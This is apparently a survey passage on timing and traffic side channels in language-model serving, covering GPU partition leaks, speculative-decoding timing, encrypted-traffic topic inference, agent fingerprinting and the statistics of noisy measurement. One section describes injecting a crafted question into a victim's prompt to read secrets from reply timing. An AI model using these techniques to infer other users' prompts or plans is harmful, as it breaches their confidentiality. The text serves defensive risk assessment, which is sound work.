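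Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into partitions that each have their own processing units and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on MIG on the GH200, a chip that combines a processor and a GPU. On the GH200, driver software shared by all partitions moves data into GPU memory when a program reads it often. The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and times them. These moves take longer when a program in another partition is also keeping the driver busy.

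The attacker used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 72% when Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the attack at one cloud provider and tested it at another. Knowing which model is running can reveal something about the task if a company sends easy goals to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

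They also estimated the combined number of tokens in a prompt and its reply, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested only 20 prompts, on a one-billion-parameter model that handled one request at a time. The attack detected the end of each reply from the activity of a program shutting down. A planner's server normally keeps running between requests, so this signal might not appear. Identifying the model has a similar limitation, since much of the pattern used to identify it seems to come from the model starting up.

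Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said untrusted tenants do not share the chip's internal link, NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack does not require tenants to share the link.

These experiments revealed whether text the attacker already had was cached, which model was running, roughly how long a reply was and sometimes whether the model had refused. None recovered the text of a reply, let alone a plan.

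### What separation achieves and costs

A dedicated server removes all these signals, because the planner no longer shares a queue, a batch or memory with other tenants. But a planner that writes twenty 16.5-second plans an hour keeps its GPU busy only about 9% of the time. If a GPU costs $3 an hour (a made-up price), the company spends about $26,000 a year, of which about $24,000 pays for idle time. Protection was worth at most $16,000 a year in the earlier example of a takeover bid, so the company would do better to share the server unless it has other confidential work to fill the idle time.

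A dedicated GPU in a shared server costs less but leaves the memory side channel open. Placing the tenants' memory under separate controllers almost closes it. In Song and colleagues' tests, a neighbour writing heavily to memory slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when the two shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. The operator needs a server with at least two controllers and has to assign each tenant's memory to the right one. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this reduces performance.

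MIG partitions let tenants share a GPU without sharing its processing units, but *PAGE404* shows that tenants can still affect each other through the driver and through the hardware that counts memory reads. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest dividing the counters between partitions and isolating the driver, but an operator cannot add separate counters to an existing chip. Partitions also have fixed sizes, so one tenant cannot use processing power that another leaves idle.

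Fixed time slots would be especially wasteful on a language-model server. Ten tenants with equal slots would each get a tenth of the GPU's time, so a plan that takes 16.5 seconds on its own could take almost three minutes. The server would also lose most of the benefit of batching, because it could no longer decode different tenants' replies in the same step.

Some services run prefill and decoding on different machines, which Pennas and colleagues mention as a way to limit the delays that long prompts cause. A planner's prompt then no longer interrupts a neighbour's streamed reply, which removes one of the signals. But prompts still wait behind each other on the prefill machines, and replies still share batches on the decoding machines. The split might even help an observer in one way, since other tenants' prompts would no longer add to delays on the decoding machines. Nobody appears to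 have measured whether the split reduces leakage overall.

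## What network observers and service providers learn from timing

Renting a whole server keeps other tenants off the planner's hardware, but the planner's messages still travel over a network. The planner may send prompts to another company's model, call tools over the internet and stream the finished plan to a customer. An internet provider, an intruder on a router or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi can record that traffic without decrypting it.

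### What encryption leaves visible

Most web services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which hides the text of a message but not when it passes, which way it is going or how long it is. McDonald and Bar Or give the rule for length:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

Here C is a small constant. For each packet, the observer can therefore record a time, a size and a direction.

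When a service sends one token per packet, an observer can estimate the token's length in characters from the packet's size. Weiss and colleagues used this in the token-length attack that led Cloudflare to pad its messages. The gap before the packet reflects the time the server took to produce the token, plus any network delay. Congestion changes the gaps but not the amount of data, so size is usually the steadier signal. Padding hides size but doesn't change the gaps, so an operator deciding whether to hide response times needs to know what an observer could learn from timing alone. Many studies report results only for the two signals combined.

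### How predictable text arrives faster

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can check several tokens in about the time it needs to generate one. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes a version in which a small model proposes the next few tokens. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. Then the small model proposes more tokens.

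Suppose the small model proposes four tokens at 5 milliseconds each and the large model's check takes 40 milliseconds. A round then takes 60 milliseconds, however many guesses survive. If all four do, the large model adds one more token and the user receives five. If the first guess fails, the user receives one. When each guess is right with probability q, regardless of the others, a round produces on average:

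$$E = 1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4$$

That is 4.1 tokens, or about 15 milliseconds per token, when q is 0.9, and 1.9 tokens, or about 31 milliseconds per token, when q is 0.5. In a plan, standard headings would probably arrive quickly, and a client's name or an unusual step more slowly.

Carlini and Nasr looked for this effect in OpenAI's models by timing the first 100 tokens of easy replies, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. Preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo were about 10% faster on the easy replies than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI had adopted, but an attacker can exploit the timing difference without knowing that.

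They then tested whether an observer could distinguish a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers. On open-source systems, they cut every reply off at 150 tokens so that its length could not reveal which request was sent, and packet times still identified the request almost every time. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested, the attack was 94.7% accurate after they had sent each request 250 times to learn its pattern.

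On Claude 3 Opus, the same attack succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the tenth packet in one recording might not contain the same token as the tenth packet in another. But each token had its own wrapper of roughly 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr used the sizes to line up the recordings, accuracy rose to 100%. Because the observer here needed the sizes to interpret the times, a low score from times alone can understate what timing adds when an observer has both.

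On the open-source systems, an observer could also use packet times to distinguish conversations about medicine from those about programming 89.5–99.8% of the time after ten messages. On the ChatGPT website, an attack that used packet sizes as well as times succeeded about 80% of the time after a single reply.

The patterns also went out of date for some models. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it over a month. It kept working on Claude, but its accuracy declined slowly on GPT-4 and suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5 near the end, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

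### Asking questions through the delay

An attacker who can add text to somebody else's prompt can ask questions about its contents and infer the answers from timing. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number between 1 and 1,000 in a prompt. The attacker could add a question but see only the timing of the reply. The question asks whether the number starts with a particular digit, in wording so awkward that the small model always guesses "no" while the large model usually answers correctly. If the correct answer is "no", the large model accepts the guess and the second token may follow immediately. If it is "yes", the large model rejects the guess and the second token has to wait for another round.

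A plain version of the question revealed the answer only 56.2% of the time. Carlini and Nasr raised this to 97.2% by having GPT-4o rephrase the question repeatedly, which cost about 20 cents. With a larger pair of models, the rate was 99.3%. The attacker can then ask about each later digit in turn, though mistakes may leave several candidates.

A planner that reads incoming email might be vulnerable to a similar attack. The sender could include a question about a confidential goal, but would also need to time the planner's output and get the planner to answer the question before doing anything else. Carlini and Nasr tested the method only on open models whose prompts contained a number.

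### One query among fifty

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) also exploits speculative decoding but relies mainly on packet size. If a server sends all the tokens from a round together, a successful round produces a larger packet than a failed one. The sequence of large and small packets forms a fingerprint of the reply.

The researchers recorded replies to 50 medical questions up to 30 times each, trained a classifier, and tested it on new recordings of the same questions. At a temperature of 0.3, which keeps randomness in the replies low, the classifier identified the question 91.6–100% of the time for three speculative-decoding methods on local machines. The paper's claim of accuracy above 90% comes from these tests, which used size rather than timing. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy stayed near 100% for the method that copies its guesses from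 stored text but fell to 61–64% for the other two.

They compared time with size on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client, using a fourth method.

| Condition | Packet sizes | Gaps between packets | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3, no extra load | 77.6% | 14.4% | 2% |
| Temperature 1.0, no extra load | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.3, simulated heavy load | 77.6% | 6.4% | 2% |

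Using the gaps is still more accurate than guessing, but not accurate enough to identify most questions. Carlini and Nasr had an easier task because they compared only two requests and chose replies that differed sharply in predictability.

The size results also depended slightly on timing, because the server sent each token in a separate packet and Wei and colleagues summed the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Heavy load could disturb that grouping. But their size results are identical with and without load at every temperature, which suggests that the simulation changed only the gaps and left the groups intact.

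When users reworded the questions, the best accuracy on the three local systems was 19–40%. In another test, Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases. The classifier named a disease with symptoms similar to the correct one 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks from the list. The packet pattern therefore carries some information about the subject as well as the exact wording, but this evidence also comes from packet size.

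A customer can also use speculation to learn about the provider's data. The method that copies its guesses from stored text can return several tokens in one round only if the store contains that sequence. A simulated customer recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by watching which tokens of its replies came out together. If a provider filled such a store with its customers' plans, one customer could recover fragments of another's plans.

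### Picking out one topic

McDonald and Bar Or designed Whisper Leak for an observer who wants to find conversations on one sensitive topic, whatever their exact wording. Their example was the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added spaces at random places in the prompts to reduce the chance that a provider's cache would distort the timing. They then trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes and the times between packets, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

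They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while guessing scores about 50% on a mixture this even.

With the best of the three classifiers for each model, the median score was about 98% from sizes alone and 72% from times alone. The table shows how much the scores varied.

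| Model and host | Tokens per message | Sizes alone | Times alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |

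An observer who had the sizes gained nothing from the times on Mistral Large, but on Claude 3 Haiku the two signals were equally useful and worked much better together. Times alone beat sizes alone on four of the 28 models, three of them from Google. Google sent many tokens in each message, which probably blurred the differences in size. The two rows for GPT-4o mini suggest that the leak depends on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself.

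Conversations on the topic would be much rarer in real surveillance, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those models, half. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 99% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, even if the observer tried to find only one relevant conversation in 20.

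The paper gives no such projection for timing alone, and the striking figures come mostly from models whose packet sizes were highly revealing. The projections also extrapolate from a fairly balanced test set to a very imbalanced setting. All these figures predate the fixes that OpenAI, Microsoft and others made in 2025.

### What agents' traffic reveals

Agents can leave more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they call tools and transfer files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the encrypted traffic between users and commercial agents. An agent that drew a diagram sent text describing the layout, made one call to an outside service, and then paused for a long time. An agent that generated an image sent a description, paused, and then sent a large burst of data. An agent that searched the research literature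 made a quick call and then sent a steady stream of text.

The AgentPrint attack counts the packets and bytes in each short time slice of a traffic recording and feeds the counts to a neural network. It was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of behaviour an agent was carrying out, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents the user was talking to. The training requests were chosen to make each agent use its special functions, so when an agent receives a casual question it can answer from general knowledge, its traffic may look much like any other chatbot's.

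Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer a user's occupation from the set of agents they used. They sorted occupations into 12 groups, and the attack produced three guesses for each user. For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, the correct group was among the three 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real participants, based on the agents they preferred to use, the figure was 69.1%. Someone who watched a company's traffic for weeks might similarly learn what kind of work its planner supports, even if no single session revealed much.

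The main results do not separate the effect of timing from the effect of how much data the agent sent. The number of packets in each slice depends on both the agent's speed and the amount it sent, while the number of bytes depends mostly on the amount. The long pauses during tool calls suggest that timing contributed, but they do not show how much.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, from September 2026, measures the effects of timing and packet size separately for single prompts. In the study, ten open models received 60 prompts in six categories, such as summaries, code and mathematics. A classifier that used only response packets and had never seen the test prompts identified the category 55.4% of the time from timing features and 49.1% from packet-size features, compared with 16.7% by chance. With all the response features, it was correct 67.4%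 of the time. Removing timing from the full set lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and removing size lowered it by 8.3.

Timing was therefore about as useful as size in this benchmark, unlike in Wei and colleagues' cloud test. The benchmark's models and recording software ran on one server, so network delay did little to distort the gaps between packets. The most common mix-up was between code and mathematics, which had similar packet timing. Timing features also identified which model wrote a reply with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Across the ten models, the median gap between response packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds.

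### Recognising the task of a team of agents

The benchmark's tests of agent teams are more relevant to planning. Teams of two to five agents worked on tasks in ten categories, including contract analysis, bug fixing and clinical reasoning. In the "star" layout, a central planner handed out the work and combined the results. In the "graph" layout, every agent could talk directly to every other. The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and the language model, and tried to identify the category of a task that was not in the training set, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

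| What the observer used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All features, all agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, without packet sizes or data volumes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic from one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic from up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The second row is the nearest available figure for timing, but its remaining features include how often the traffic changed direction and how many packets came in a row, as well as pauses and gaps. Timing features alone would probably do somewhat worse. In both layouts, the most informative features mostly measured the amount of data, particularly the data that agents sent to the model. For example, an agent that analyses a contract has to send the contract. Padding would therefore remove much of the signal without changing the timing.

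Classifiers that used a single agent's traffic were more accurate in the star layout, perhaps because all coordination there passes through one planner. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on one layout was tested on the other. An observer who trains a classifier on their own copy of an agent system would therefore need to reproduce how the agents coordinate, which an outsider may not know.

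The test conditions favoured the observer. Every agent used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on one machine, and the recorded traffic never left it. A real system might use several models hosted by different companies, with network delays and other customers' requests affecting the timing. The test was also closed-world, meaning that every run belonged to one of the ten categories, and the researchers assumed that the observer knew when each run began and ended.

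Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for unapproved AI agents on a Windows computer by examining running programs and their connections, not packet times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every ordinary program that Canale and Soulis had built to behave like an agent. A traffic classifier that does well in closed-world tests could make the same mistake on a kind of work missing from its training set.

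The paper's abstract gives 2,838 multi-agent runs, but its methods section gives 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. The design allowed for up to 4,500 runs (150 tasks in two layouts, each repeated up to 15 times). The 3,970 figure is better to use because the methods section explains how it was reached. The smaller number may come from an earlier stage of data collection, but the paper does not say so. The abstract also reports higher accuracies than the detailed results, with 76.7% rather than 67.4% for prompt categories and 90.7% rather than 85–86% for agent tasks.

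### Estimating the size of a provider's model

Customers can also use timing to learn about the provider. Companies often keep the size of their models secret, but *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, NightVision, that estimates it from outside. NightVision estimates a model's width, or hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, from the probabilities that some services report for each output token. It uses timing to estimate the model's depth, which is its number of layers.

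The attacker sends long prompts and requests very short replies, so that prefill takes up most of the response time. In each layer, the model compares the tokens of the prompt with one another, so doubling a long prompt roughly quadruples this part of the work. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time as:

$$T \approx c + \beta L d n^2$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, L is the number of layers, d is the width, and c and β are constants that the attacker measures on open models of known size. The attacker then times the secret model at several prompt lengths and finds how steeply the time rises with n². If the time rises 1.5 times as steeply as it does for a 32-layer model of the same width, the secret model has about 48 layers.

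The last step converts depth and width into a number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. For a design like that of Meta's Llama 3, the formula simplifies to:

$$\text{parameters} \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

V is the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a V of 128,000 and a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 gives 8.0 billion parameters, and a depth of 48 gives 11.5 billion. An error in the depth therefore causes an almost proportional error in the estimated size.

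The estimates are rough. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average error in depth and size was around 50% when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width. Estimates for some models were much closer, such as Qwen2.5-7B, with errors of 16% and 14%. For smaller models, errors often exceeded 100%. The Qwen3.5 family needed a different value of β, so an attacker who did not recognise the family would get the wrong depth. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and Ellis and colleagues had not tried the timing method across varied serving systems.

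Timing accounts for little of the attack's cost. Ellis and colleagues allow 10 million tokens for it, while estimating the width takes a median of about 400 billion. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, timing would cost $10 and estimating the width would cost $400,000. A customer who already knew the width would need to pay only for the timing.

A component that can send long prompts to a planner might use the same method to judge whether a large or a small model handles its requests. If the planner always writes a full plan, the component could not limit the output to one token, so decoding time would obscure the signal unless the service streamed its replies and the component timed only the first token.

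### The gaps between a customer's calls

Providers can also time the pauses between a customer's calls. The traffic studies above did not measure how much these pauses reveal, so the following is inference from how agents work.

A model provider usually sees the text of a tool call and, in the next prompt, the result. The pause between them adds information about how the customer obtained that result, because it can include time spent waiting for people as well as for tools. If most of a planner's searches of a company's contract archive take 0.2 seconds and one takes 40 seconds, the provider might infer that the slow search covered a much larger archive, even if the result is only "no match". A 20-minute pause before a payment could mean that a person has to approve it, and a series of such pauses could show when that person is at work.

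A company might use a model on its own server for the most sensitive step of a job and send the rest to an outside provider. The provider would see a pause while the private model ran, and that pause may be its only information about the step. If it could guess the private model's speed and assumed that nothing else happened during the pause, it could estimate how much the model wrote. For example, if the model took half a second to produce its first token and then wrote 50 tokens a second, a pause of 12.5 seconds would correspond to about 600 tokens.

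The pause between two requests to a tool provider includes the model's work, any calls to other tools and any queueing at the model provider. If a planner searches for flights and searches again 2 seconds later, it probably wrote little in between. If it waits 30 seconds, it may have written a long comparison, called a hotel website or waited in the model provider's queue. The tool provider cannot tell which from one pause. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the tool provider can infer only that the model wrote at most 1,500 tokens in sequence.

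A tool provider that handles thousands of searches from the same agent could learn its usual pauses and notice unusual ones. It could also compare customers who use the same agent software, since a pause that occurs in all their jobs probably comes from the software and not from any one customer's goal. The provider may still learn more from the content of the calls, because two searches for flights to the same city reveal more about a plan than the time between them does.

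A company that runs both the model and one of the tools can combine its timing records from the two. It knows exactly how long its model spent on prefill and decoding, so it can subtract that time from the pause between tool calls. The remainder is time spent in the customer's own software, other companies' tools and the network. If separate companies ran the model and the tool, neither could subtract the model's time without the other's records.

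## How noise and rarity limit the inference

Many of the attacks described so far ran on quiet machines, or on test sets in which the target was common. On a live service, other customers' requests and changing network delays blur the timings, and most plans have nothing to do with the secret an observer wants. Whether a live service still leaks anything useful depends mainly on how large the timing difference is, how often the observer can measure it and how rare the target is.

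### How many measurements a difference needs

Suppose a response takes one of two average times, depending on a secret, and the observer knows both averages. The observer takes n measurements and guesses "slow" if their average falls above the midpoint. Averaging shrinks the noise in proportion to the square root of n. To keep the chance of error at Φ(−z) in each direction, the observer needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{2z\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

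Here δ is the difference between the two average times, σ is the standard deviation of one measurement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 5% corresponds to a z of 1.645. If δ is 100 milliseconds and σ is 200 milliseconds, the formula gives 43.3, so the observer needs 44 measurements. Doubling σ or halving δ would require four times as many measurements.

An observer who does not know the averages needs more measurements, 87 of the unknown case and 87 of a known fast one, to compare the two.

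The rule also assumes that the measurements are independent and the noise is roughly normal. Measurements on a shared server often aren't independent, because one busy period slows every measurement taken during it. Suppose such shared slowdowns account for a tenth of the variance in the example above. Averaging removes the other nine tenths but leaves a standard deviation of about 63 milliseconds, so the error rate stays at or above about 21% however many measurements the observer takes. Mixing in reference requests helps, because a slowdown that affects both kinds of request cancels out of the comparison.

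### How finely attackers can time a remote server

Repeated measurement over a network can reveal very small timing differences. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, measured events to within 15–100 microseconds across the internet and as little as 100 nanoseconds over a local network. Their server waited a requested length of time before replying, so they could check each estimate against the true value.

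The noise was far from normally distributed. Most replies arrived within a narrow range, but a long tail came much later. In a 2007 manuscript of the article, Crosby and colleagues explain that this made the mean and the median unreliable. They got better results from low percentiles of the response times, usually below the 6th. The fastest reply was less reliable than these percentiles, although one might expect it to contain the least delay. The researchers chose the best percentiles in hindsight, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

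Distance and heavy server load gave little protection. In one set of measurements, the machine with the least noise was on another continent. Heavy load on an ordinary web server added only about a microsecond of noise once the attacker had 1,000 measurements.

Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues (2020), in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, found a way to avoid network noise. The attacker puts two requests in one packet, so the server receives them together and processes them at the same time. One request takes a known time, and the other takes a time that depends on the secret. The attacker looks at which reply the server sent first rather than measuring response times, and later network delays cannot change that order. The table shows how many measurements the researchers needed for 95% accuracy.

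| Difference in processing time | Request pairs, by order of reply | Single requests within Europe, by clock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds | 39,342 | Over 100,000 |
| 1 microsecond | 466 | Over 100,000 |
| 10 microseconds | 11 | 23,220 |
| 20 microseconds | 6 | 2,926 |
| 50 microseconds | 6 | 333 |

The sample-size rule fits the middle column fairly well at first. A difference ten times larger should need a hundredth as many measurements, about 393, and the researchers needed 466.

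The method also worked on HackerOne, a website where security researchers privately report flaws to companies. An attacker who lured a company's employee to a malicious page could find out whether a search of the company's private reports returned any results, using fewer than 20 pairs of requests. The leak had looked too noisy to exploit until there was a better way to measure it. HackerOne had received eight reports of a timing attack on this search function and paid a reward only for this one, because it was the first to demonstrate a feasible attack.

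### Whether these methods work on model servers

Van Goethem and colleagues say their attack requires the requests to arrive together, the server to process them at the same time, and the replies to leave in the order the work finishes. A model service could meet all three conditions, but a gateway might send the two requests to different copies of the model. Continuous batching also makes the order much coarser, because an attacker can't tell which of two requests needed less work if both finish in the same step. Steps last milliseconds or more, so the attack could not come close to a resolution of 100 nanoseconds.

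The order in which a server handles requests can still leak information if it takes the best-matching prompts first, as in the cache attack that Yan and Zhang tested. A production server handles many requests at once, which blurs the signal. But they point out that an attacker can remove some of this noise by filling the other places with slow requests, which forces the server to take the attacker's probes one by one. Their defence still worked in this situation and with 16 requests running at once.

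Comparing the order of replies requires the attacker to send both requests, so it suits cache probes better than timing somebody else's plan. It also removes noise from variation in network delay, which hardly matters for plans. Network delay on Van Goethem and colleagues' route within Europe had a standard deviation of about one millisecond, while plans can differ by many seconds. Queues, batches and the varying length of the text cause larger errors, which comparing the order of replies does not remove.

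Another tenant faces more noise than a component waiting for its own reply. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) tested whether customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could detect one another's work. One requester sent either a new prompt of about 98,000 to 131,000 tokens or a prompt of 64 tokens. Other requests, called "listeners", arrived just before and after it, as in the burst attack that *Where the Savings Go* had demonstrated in a laboratory. The requester's own wait for its first token revealed the long prompt with an advantage of 0.76 to more than 0.99, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The listeners' waits showed no signal beyond measurement noise, with upper bounds on their advantage of 0.019–0.037 for a single listener and 0.051–0.148 for a burst.

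This supports, with reservations, the claim that large services are too noisy for one tenant to spy on another. The test covered long prompts, which slow their neighbours in a different way than long plans do. The services may also have run the requests on separate machines, in which case separation protected customers more than noise did. Finally, a bound of 0.148 does not rule out a weak signal that many repetitions could strengthen.

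### When the observer gets only one look

The sample-size rule is of little use when an observer cannot repeat the measurement. A planner usually generates each plan only once. Even if the planner returned to the same goal every night, an observer would need more than six weeks to collect 44 timings, and the company might change the model or the hardware in that time.

A cache probe can spoil the next one, because the server also caches the attacker's guess. Sun and Xiao found that sending several probes almost simultaneously did not help on their test system, because the router sent the later ones to the machine where the first had just stored the text. Clearing the cache between probes would also remove the victim's copy. The attacker therefore gets one measurement each time the victim sends the text. Without any defence on that system, one probe for a long shared opening had an advantage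 of 0.17 to 0.22. An attacker who started with even odds would guess correctly about 59–61% of the time.

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, the attacker could measure each guess several times because sending the chatbot an ordinary request put the hidden system prompt back in the cache. An attacker can often do this with standing instructions, but not with a goal that the planner handles only once.

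Single measurements can also be much more informative than Sun and Xiao's. In the 2024 audit of commercial services by Gu and colleagues, a classifier that used response times to separate cache hits from misses had an average precision of 0.70 to 1.00, where guessing would score about 0.5. Their long prompts helped the classifier. They also let the victim send a prompt several times, in case the provider spread requests over servers with separate caches. In the *InputSnatch* (2024) experiments, the response times of hits and misses did not overlap, so one measurement was enough.

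High load can also hide timing differences. In *Queuing for Secrets*, Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues (2026) timed a WordPress website on their own server to see whether they could distinguish logged-in users from logged-out ones. With the server at 40% of capacity, raising the observations from 16 to 100 made the two groups easier to separate. At 70%, the groups overlapped so much that they were hard to distinguish even with 100 observations. Pennas and colleagues saw a similar effect on model servers, where high load almost hid the difference between cache hits and misses.

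Load also shifts the averages. In a standard model of a server that divides its capacity equally among waiting jobs, the average response time is:

$$E[R] = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

A job that would take two seconds alone takes 3.3 seconds on average when 40% of capacity is in use. A one-second job takes the same time on average when 70% is in use. An observer who learned the times under a lighter morning load could therefore mistake short jobs for long ones when the load rises in the afternoon.

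Bozzolan and colleagues deal with this by estimating the load from the response times. They then calculate how likely each kind of request is to produce the time they observed at that load. On popular websites, their method beat an earlier attack that compared raw timings. Their method assumes the load stays steady while the attacker measures, and the attacker can send examples of each kind of request beforehand.

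### Large gaps and variable plans

A single observation suffices if the timing difference is large enough. With n = 1, the sample-size rule requires a difference of about 3.3 standard deviations for 5% error, close to Crosby and colleagues' rule of thumb of 3.4. The routine and moderate plans in the earlier three-class example differ by 12 seconds, so one observation can separate them if the noise has a standard deviation below about 3.6 seconds. Network delay normally adds far less noise than that.

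The earlier example gave all plans of the same kind the same length, but a model's replies to the same prompt can vary widely in length. *CASTILLO* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of reply length can reach half the average, even with fixed settings. If both kinds of plan varied that much, routine plans would average 4.5 seconds with a standard deviation of about 2, and moderate plans 16.5 seconds with a standard deviation of about 8. If the times were normally distributed, an observer using a cut-off of 6.9 seconds would misjudge about 12% of plans of each kind. A more precise clock would not help, because the plans vary in length.

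Real reply lengths also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which means that replies far longer than usual are more common than it would predict. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports this from a test with 1,000 prompts and 100 replies to each, and *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 16 replies per prompt. An unusually long wait may therefore come from an ordinary goal on which the model happened to write a lot. When the planner does repeat a goal, a few such replies can distort the average, so the observer would do better to use the median.

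Even if no measurement repeats exactly, several different ones can bear on the same secret. Van Goethem and colleagues attacked a Wi-Fi login method whose running time depended on the password and on a random value that changed with every attempt. The attacker could not average out the noise, because each attempt involved a new calculation. But comparing the order of two replies gave the wrong answer less than 0.38% of the time, and each comparison ruled out about a third of the remaining passwords. About 40 comparisons were enough to find one password in a list of 14 million, with an overall success rate of:

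$$(1 - 0.0038)^{40} \approx 86\%$$

A planner that never writes the same plan twice could be exposed in a similar way if many of its plans depend on one secret, such as which company it is preparing to buy.

### Rare targets and false alarms

An observer can measure accurately and still be wrong most of the time if the target is rare. Suppose a timing test detects 90% of takeover plans and wrongly flags 1% of other plans, and one plan in 1,000 concerns a takeover. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

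$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%$$

Out of 100,000 plans, 100 concern takeovers and the test detects 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900.

Because only 8% of alarms are correct, an observer who bought shares after each one would usually buy the wrong ones. The test is more useful for choosing which companies to investigate, since it narrows 100,000 plans to 1,089 and keeps nine tenths of the real targets. An alarm is also more reliable when the observer already has other evidence of a takeover. If news reports suggest a 50% chance of one, an alarm from the same test is right about 99% of the time.

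Watching one user repeatedly can change the result just as much. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the user is working on a takeover by 90, the ratio of the two detection rates. If one user in 1,000 is working only on a takeover, a first alarm makes it about 8% likely that the user who triggered it is that one. A second alarm from the same user raises this to 89%, if the two errors are independent. The observer must also count the plans that raised no alarm, because among 999 ordinary users who each request 20 plans, about 17 will trigger two or more alarms by chance. The user working on the takeover would trigger about 18 in 20 plans.

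A user who mixes sensitive and ordinary work can also stand out over time. If someone requests 600 plans in a month and 30 of them concern the takeover, the test would raise about 33 alarms, compared with about six for an ordinary user. The observer would then know which user to watch, though perhaps not which plans concerned the takeover.

However, the errors may not be independent. If an ordinary user regularly asks for market reports that take as long to write as takeover plans, the test could raise a false alarm every time, and more observations would only make the observer more confident in the mistake.

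### Why test accuracy overstates success

Most accuracy figures for traffic attacks come from closed-world tests, in which every task belongs to a category the classifier was trained on. In use, the classifier also processes traffic from other kinds of tasks and still assigns it to one of those categories. In the September 2026 traffic benchmark, for example, accuracy in sorting agents' tasks into ten categories was 85–86%. If only a fifth of a company's tasks belonged to those categories, at most about 17% of all the labels would be correct, even if the classifier were as accurate on that fifth as in the test.

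A researcher can add a "none of these" category, but then has to find examples of everything else people might ask a planner to do. The classifier will also start to reject some real targets.

Balanced tests hide the effect of rarity too. A classifier with 90% detection and 1% false alarms scores about 94.5% when half the cases are targets, although in the takeover example only 8% of its alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or tried to correct for this with projections for rare topics, but such projections need very large tests because small tests cannot measure low false-alarm rates. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary plans, a test with 300 ordinary plans has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

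### A checklist for practical exploitation

An operator can judge whether someone could exploit a particular timing by checking five conditions. An attack is unlikely to succeed unless all five hold.

1. The observer has access to the timing, either directly or through a resource that the planner's work slows down or speeds up. The observer also needs some way to tell the planner's work from other people's.
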